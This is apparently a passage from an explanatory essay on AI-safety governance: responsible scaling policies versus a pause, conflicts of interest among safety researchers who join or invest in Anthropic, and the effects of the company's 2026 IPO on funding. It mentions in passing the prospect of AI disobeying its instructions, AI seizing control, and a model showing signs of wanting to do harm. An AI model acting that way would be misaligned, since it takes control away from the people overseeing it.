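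The plan also needed governments to act. In early 2025, a reviewer wrote that the claim "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, though a similar claim might be true of RSPs enforced by international regulation. By then the reviewer saw no likely way to get good policies at 80% of companies in time, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for its next level of risk. Hubinger answered that government regulation had been the second step of his plan all along. Anthropic later loosened its policy, as the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* records.

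Other critics objected to what supporters of RSPs left unsaid. One feared that policymakers would get too favorable an impression of RSPs. Another would have been more sympathetic if supporters had openly said they also wanted a moratorium. A harsher essay accused many people in AI safety of lying by publicly understating their belief that there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die.

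In *We're Not Ready* (October 2023), Karnofsky, who was still at Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if companies developed AI that powerful soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on more capable models, on the hardware for training them and on the most important improvements in algorithms. This pause, which was very close to what PauseAI wanted, might last for decades, perhaps with small advances in between.

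Karnofsky held back from campaigning for a pause because he feared it would be only partial. He thought researchers might move to countries without one. A ban on large training runs alone might lead to a sudden leap forward, an objection that Elmore also took seriously. If enforcement was weak, careful people might stop working on AI while everyone else continued.

He did not reject every partial pause, however. He thought an American law against training models beyond the current state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first and no international agreement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if it was poorly enforced and likely to be reversed by the next president. He had little confidence in either judgment. Because his view depended so heavily on public support, it gives some reason to build that support. He wrote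 in a footnote that at least someone should be trying to win a pause.

He supported RSPs as a compromise that could also attract people who thought the danger was distant or small. He expected regulation to be necessary too, and stricter than anything the companies would impose on themselves.

Karnofsky came closer than Hubinger to addressing the charge of capture, though mainly by disclosing his ties. He noted his marriage and, through his wife, a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. One reader who agreed with the first half of the post wondered how far those interests explained why he favored RSPs over an immediate pause. Another told him he should have been much more vocal, given his influence over Open Philanthropy's money.

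The post is evidence against the idea that his ties had made him think AI was safe. It does not show whether those ties influenced his choice of strategy, because that choice rested on political predictions he admitted he was uncertain about, and a person's interests can sway an uncertain judgment without the person noticing.

### Pausing later

Carl Shulman objected to an early pause more strongly than Karnofsky did. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained why he had not signed the March 2023 letter, although he supported the later statement on extinction risk. He judged a pause by what people could do with the extra time. He expected progress to speed up greatly once AI could automate AI research, and the danger of AI seizing control to arise in the same period. Having six months instead of two to make a system safe could then make an enormous difference. He also expected political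 support to be stronger by then, because everyone would have seen what AI could do.

Shulman also thought an early pause might leave the wrong people ahead. The least worried companies would gain ground if only those that worried about extinction stopped, and the United States and its allies would lose some of their lead if they stopped alone, particularly since the letter applied to training large models and would have let other countries keep building chip factories and data centers. A closer race would leave the leader with less time to spend on safety. Shulman's best case was an international agreement to control the pace of AI during the most dangerous period. His second best was a race between large blocs of countries in which the leader was far enough ahead to slow down, and his worst was a close race among companies.

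He also thought a pause was a poor use of political influence because it would infuriate people who did not share the worry and do little for safety. He preferred alignment research and giving governments the ability to supervise the companies.

Elmore had already rejected waiting for the right moment. She told The Inside View that it was like planning to brake just before a cliff without knowing where the cliff was, and that anyone who knew when AI would become dangerous would have solved much of the problem. In her view, campaigners have to start early because governments act slowly. She did not count on an accident to alert people first.

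Shulman and Elmore may both be right, because a campaign that begins now could win the kind of international agreement Shulman preferred, to take effect later. They still disagree about whether campaigning early uses up support or creates it. Hubinger is closer to Elmore on this point. He quoted an argument that political influence grows when people use it successfully, and that saving it for later is a mistake. He drew a different conclusion because he thought a push for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could succeed early and a push for a pause could not.

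Shulman's case is about the merits of a pause and does not discuss capture at all.

### The case for working inside, and Ellen's case against

The defense of working at the companies is relevant to capture. It starts from the claim that researchers need access to the newest models. Karnofsky also thought researchers could learn a huge amount about alignment from these models.

Remmelt Ellen, the critic who had complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, argued the opposite in February 2024, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. Ellen gave four reasons:

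- Companies make their models more complex and connect them to more of the world faster than safety researchers can find general ways to control them.
- Safety research helps to make models more useful and easier to sell, and research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them.
- Competition changes the job. DeepMind merged with the more commercial Google Brain, OpenAI took Microsoft's money, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. An employee whose manager assigns different work must do it or leave.
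- A visible safety team helps a company to recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

Ellen also made a version of Elmore's argument, writing that working long hours among people on the same payroll harms a researcher's judgment about safety. Her only evidence was that one company researcher had offered to read her work and then been too busy. She had also heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend time on its Gemini model, but could not confirm it.

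80,000 Hours disagreed. In a reply signed "Benjamin", it said that a job at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". In its published advice, the nonprofit called for enormous care before joining an organization that might do great harm, but also suggested that faster progress by careful companies might keep less careful ones out. Ellen pointed out that three racing companies could all say this about themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considered it reasonable to do real safety work at a company one had carefully assessed, but strongly opposed helping to build more powerful models for the sake of one's career.

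A commenter on Ellen's post made the counterfactual argument that if you turn down the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will look almost as safe as before. Ellen replied, "I’d rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs." Ellen argued that if effective altruist groups stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that something was wrong. This answer is stronger than it sounds, because the companies can replace an employee more easily than the approval of people known for wanting to do good. Another reader raised the same concern, asking whether 80,000 Hours improved the companies' reputation by lending them its own.

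The commenter then argued that capture could work in reverse. Because people who work together come to believe similar things, a worried employee who keeps arguing that AI could kill everyone should make the whole company more worried. Someone else added that engineers take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with a person who fears it. The first commenter also recommended jobs building more capable models, arguing that managers can easily dismiss a warning from the safety team but find it harder to ignore one from an engineer.

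This is the most direct reply to Elmore's charge, and it relies on the same social pressure she described. The pressure can work in both directions, but safety staff are a minority, and their managers control their pay and assignments. Neither side had data on which influence was stronger.

Ellen said that having safety researchers inside the companies might do more good than harm if employees were willing to become whistleblowers. The commenter replied that there was nothing to expose yet, because current models could not threaten humanity and everyone knew the companies were trying to build AGI. The commenter expected people to give up their jobs to report the danger once it became real. Ellen thought that would be too late, and wanted employees to start by reporting harms that were already happening, such as the use of copyrighted work to train models. Waiting also assumes that researchers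 will still recognize the danger and be willing to speak after years at the company.

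## The dispute as the ties grew, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, after some time at the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which his wife and brother-in-law ran. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman reported it in February, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. As a "member of technical staff" reporting to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, he worked on the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP). He had supported such policies from outside in 2023, as a compromise, and was now helping to revise the commitments by which outsiders judged the company.

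### A "courage problem"

In June 2025 Elmore wrote on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that the movement had "a serious courage problem". She said she could live with people who had a different strategy, but she was disappointed that they were afraid to go against the AI companies or lose the legitimacy that came with knowing them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed and said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that racing could well kill everyone. A technical researcher who sometimes worked with the companies also agreed, and reported that policy professionals were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. That fear may have little to do with the companies, since people who work on policy also want to impress politicians.

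Another reader guessed that most effective altruists opposed a pause because they thought it would increase the danger, but that most also disliked the companies' racing and resistance to regulation. A poll of EA Forum users fits this fairly well, with 13% wanting never to build AGI, 26% wanting a pause now, and only 5% wanting to go faster. These percentages are a rough guide, because the poll's date and sample size are unclear and people who answer forum polls may not be typical.

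They also don't address Elmore's complaint. She conceded that effective altruists in other countries might not support the AI companies, but said they were not the influential ones. She was criticizing people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, and those who worked for Anthropic, sat on its board or turned down her grant applications. Testing her claim would require a survey of the fairly small group who direct the field's money and run its organizations.

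Elmore also proposed a standard for everyone else, writing that "it should hurt to work with AI companies" and that people should be looking for excuses not to, even if they had an important reason to keep up the relationship.

### Tallinn's reasons for investing

Remmelt Ellen, who had argued in 2024 against doing safety research at the companies, published a long criticism of Anthropic in 2025. Ellen called its founders "moderate accelerationists" who had scaled up the GPT models at OpenAI in the name of safety, then started a rival company that competed on capabilities. Ellen thought each step had brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing the founders did later could make up for it. Ellen also blamed the safety community for supplying engineers and money.

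Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first investment round, replied in the comments. He said it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it. His policy was roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have existed without him, probably with ordinary venture capital. He added that he could give away more when he was richer, and that his shares would do best if AI advanced quickly, which is when the world would most need his donations.

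This is a sensible hedge, but an investor brings a reputation as well as money. Tallinn granted that having "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was unsure. He had hesitated at the time because investing risked signaling approval, and he had discussed that risk with Yudkowsky. He was still not convinced that the world would be better if he had declined.

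Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or become biased in the company's favor. Tallinn's three reasons all concern the money's effects on the world, and none covers how owning the shares affects the owner's judgment.

An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 said they had dealt with this by writing down what would make them quit, both before starting and again when new issues arose. They had also resolved not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. One trigger was a severe or willful violation of the RSP, or misleading the public about it. Such a condition helps only if someone can tell when it has been met, and after Anthropic issued a third version of the policy, a reader asked what would still count as a violation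 if the company could change the rules whenever they became burdensome.

### Carlsmith's move and "Sellout"

At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked since 2019 and had led the team investigating how much danger advanced AI posed. He was due to join Anthropic in mid-November to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written principles behind it. Carlsmith (2025) explained his reasons at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* and addressed the objections one by one.

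He began with the job itself, which was to decide what values and instructions to give increasingly powerful AI systems. He thought this was an unprecedented problem that suited a philosopher. He admitted that the main danger probably comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, which better instructions would not fix, but he thought the work was worth trying. He also wanted to see up close what he had been writing about from a distance.

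Carlsmith thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a leading company can study the newest models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation. But he counted its part in speeding up the AI race as a harm, and he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He did not think his choice depended on whether Anthropic was doing more good than harm, because one person can do good work at an organization that is harmful overall.

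He agreed with PauseAI that restraining AI development was extremely important. But he argued that somebody still had to do the safety research that a pause would allow time for, and he did not want to rely entirely on a very long halt. He accepted that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent and that he was adding to the problem.

He then discussed his own independence. He had agreed with Anthropic that it would need to approve only what he published about his work there, and that he could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He would treat losing the ability to write as a strong reason to leave. He knew that colleagues can change a person's views, and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his. But he did not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right.

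Carlsmith also took shares in the company. One reader said that, as a basic precaution, people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if they decide it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but said the sum was too large to refuse casually. He wanted to be able to give money away and to have security and freedom for himself and his family. He said he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it.

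Another Anthropic employee, who also held shares, said the shares hardly affected their decisions, and that friends and colleagues, a stable high-status job, and the pleasure of being in the know had more influence. The first reader replied that even honorable people rationalize when the right answer is unclear. If the employee ranked these pressures correctly, giving up the shares would remove only the weakest one, and Elmore's points about jobs and friendships matter more than her point about money.

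Carlsmith openly put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, said no company had an adequate plan, and wrote that a wiser world would not allow Anthropic or its competitors to build superintelligence now. The only viable justification he saw for building it was that someone else might do so anyway.

Elmore answered on Twitter with one word, "Sellout." She explained the reply in 2026 to Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and is a member of PauseAI US. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she objected that Carlsmith had listed the reasons not to join Anthropic and then joined, as if listing them had settled the matter. She disliked seeing people congratulate him, and she thought that hiring someone so admired reassured Anthropic's other employees that they had chosen well.

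The objection has force, because writing down a doubt takes little effort and does not slow AI development. It is less fair to say that he offered only doubts, since he also gave an argument about what a pause is for, which Elmore did not address in her answer. Her suggestion that he found the job too exciting to refuse is a guess about his motives.

Carlsmith's post is also an unusually detailed record of what he believed before he joined, which anyone can compare with his later views. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it was safe, but Carlsmith had not. He said he supported the right kind of global ban but wanted to think through the condition about public support, and might still sign.

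### Living on Anthropic's shares

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an IPO. Huamani's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported that the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

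Much of this wealth may go to charity. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price, as Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is about fourteen times what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed to all its causes since 2014. Anthropic, which has some 5,300 employees, also matches their gifts of shares with shares of its own. An employee had explained in a comment on Carlsmith's post that Anthropic matched gifts three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. Faisal (2026) cited an estimate of $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching gifts in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*.

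AI safety groups will get only part of this money, since these donors also care about global poverty and animals. But the field is so small that even a small part could exceed its present income. The worry about dependence arises because a safety group that lived on these gifts and recommended a global pause would lose money if the pause happened. If a pause halved Anthropic's share price, for example, it would also halve the value of the unsold shares that employees had promised to give, and of the matching shares. Even if no donor threatened the group, its staff might come to find other projects more promising.

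So far this is a prediction. Pollard noted that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of the money has yet to arrive. In a comment on Ellen's post, a newcomer to the field gave a secondhand account, without names, of people complaining that Open Philanthropy's funding made it harder to campaign publicly, because they feared the effect on Anthropic.

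People still criticize Anthropic openly. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, an EA Forum post, urged Anthropic's staff to reconsider working on its models or to demand much stronger governance. Huamani reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Cari Tuna told The New York Times that they had moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell which organization's budget now depends on the value of those shares.

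PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute. This creates a different kind of dependence, because PauseAI has a reason to please a donor that wants strong measures against AI companies. Some of PauseAI's funding may also come from the AI industry. Tallinn has said that the institute has had a policy similar to his, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety.

### The claims in Elmore's 2026 interview

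Elmore told Shapira in mid-2026 that Anthropic had taken over effective altruism. Much of what she said about people was right, including the moves by Karnofsky and Carlsmith, but she was less reliable about money. She said Moskovitz gave "either five hundred or seven hundred million dollars" to start Anthropic. When Anthropic raised its first round, it announced a total of $124 million, and Moskovitz was one of several investors. She may have been thinking of FTX, which invested $500 million later.

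She also said Open Philanthropy had two seats on OpenAI's board, held by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to remove Sam Altman in 2023. The 2017 grant came with one seat, which Karnofsky took. Her most damaging claim was that people at Open Philanthropy privately called Anthropic "our player". She said she had learned this later but did not name her source, so the claim is hearsay.

Adding to her old complaint about grants, she said she had learned how to propose a new cause to Open Philanthropy while at Rethink Priorities, whose main client was the foundation. When she proposed a pause that way, its staff gave her reasons for refusing that she later decided were untrue. She did not tell Shapira what the reasons were, so it is impossible to judge whether they were excuses.

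Her case was stronger on the RSP. She said that Anthropic had dropped its commitments twice, each time saying it now knew better, although the point of a commitment was to let outsiders check the company's behavior. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute similarly described the original pledge as a promise to stop building if Anthropic believed its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. The institute's headline attributed the loosening of the pledge to competition with other AI companies. "Dropped" is still too simple, since Anthropic replaced each version with another. But Evan Hubinger had offered RSPs in 2023 as a better kind of pause, and a promise to stop is worth much less if the company can rewrite it as the time to stop approaches.

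Karnofsky gives the best defense of flexibility, speaking for himself and expressly not for Anthropic. Asked at what level of capability he would halt development, he said no level would decide it. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. If nobody could tell what it wanted, he would ask what stopping would achieve, since other companies might follow and governments might act, or everyone might laugh and carry on. This is reasonable, but it relies on a political judgment by people inside the company instead of a rule that outsiders could check, and capture would do the most damage to that kind of judgment.

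Elmore's clearest example of capture was Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter many people in the field rely on. She compared him to a bank regulator who has an office in the bank and comes to think of its employees as his colleagues. By her account, she asked when he would write about the RSP changes, and he said he would when Anthropic had "a minute to breathe", because the company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Shapira replied that Mowshowitz says openly that AI will probably kill everyone and criticizes companies for dangerous training methods. Elmore answered that he still uses and praises the models.

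Shapira then pointed out that he praised Claude and owned AI stocks, and asked whether she spared him because they had known each other for years. "It could be that that's happening," she said. She did criticize him, telling him that investing in AI was morally corrupting, but her concession supports her general point about friendship and shows that it applies to activists too.

Shapira and Elmore disagreed most about motives. Shapira thought it was useful to tell people that taking a job at an AI company was wrong, but unfair to publicly claim to know why they did it. Elmore replied that the industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt. She said Yudkowsky had also objected to her methods and had told her he feared what she would do with power in his movement. His institute wants the same international treaty as PauseAI US, so people who agree with her about a pause and have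 no AI company job to protect can still dislike the way she campaigns.

In 2026 the White House restricted Fable, a new Anthropic model, and Elmore was surprised to see people who had asked for regulation take the company's side. Shapira thought Fable was useful and not yet dangerous enough to threaten civilization. People can want regulation and still object to a particular order, especially one that Elmore herself called a "bizarro" way to regulate. Their reaction would be stronger evidence of capture if they had defended an identical order against OpenAI.

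### From company offices to Congress

By then Elmore had moved from San Francisco to Washington. She told Shapira that she had expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting against the industry, but it now focused on helping voters speak to their members of Congress. She thought the early protests had been worthwhile because they answered the obvious question of why nobody was in the street if AI was so dangerous. Others had since taken up protesting, including Guido Reichstadter, who held a hunger strike at Anthropic.

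In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. PauseAI condemned the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, blamed PauseAI's rhetoric and found that the attacker had held an account on the international group's public chat server. According to Elmore, whose organization did not run the server, the attacker had never completed the steps to become a member, had written nothing violent on the server, and had received a warning for a remark about the end being near. Elmore told Shapira that if warning about AI could inspire violence, so could calling her a violent revolutionary, and that she had received frightening messages.
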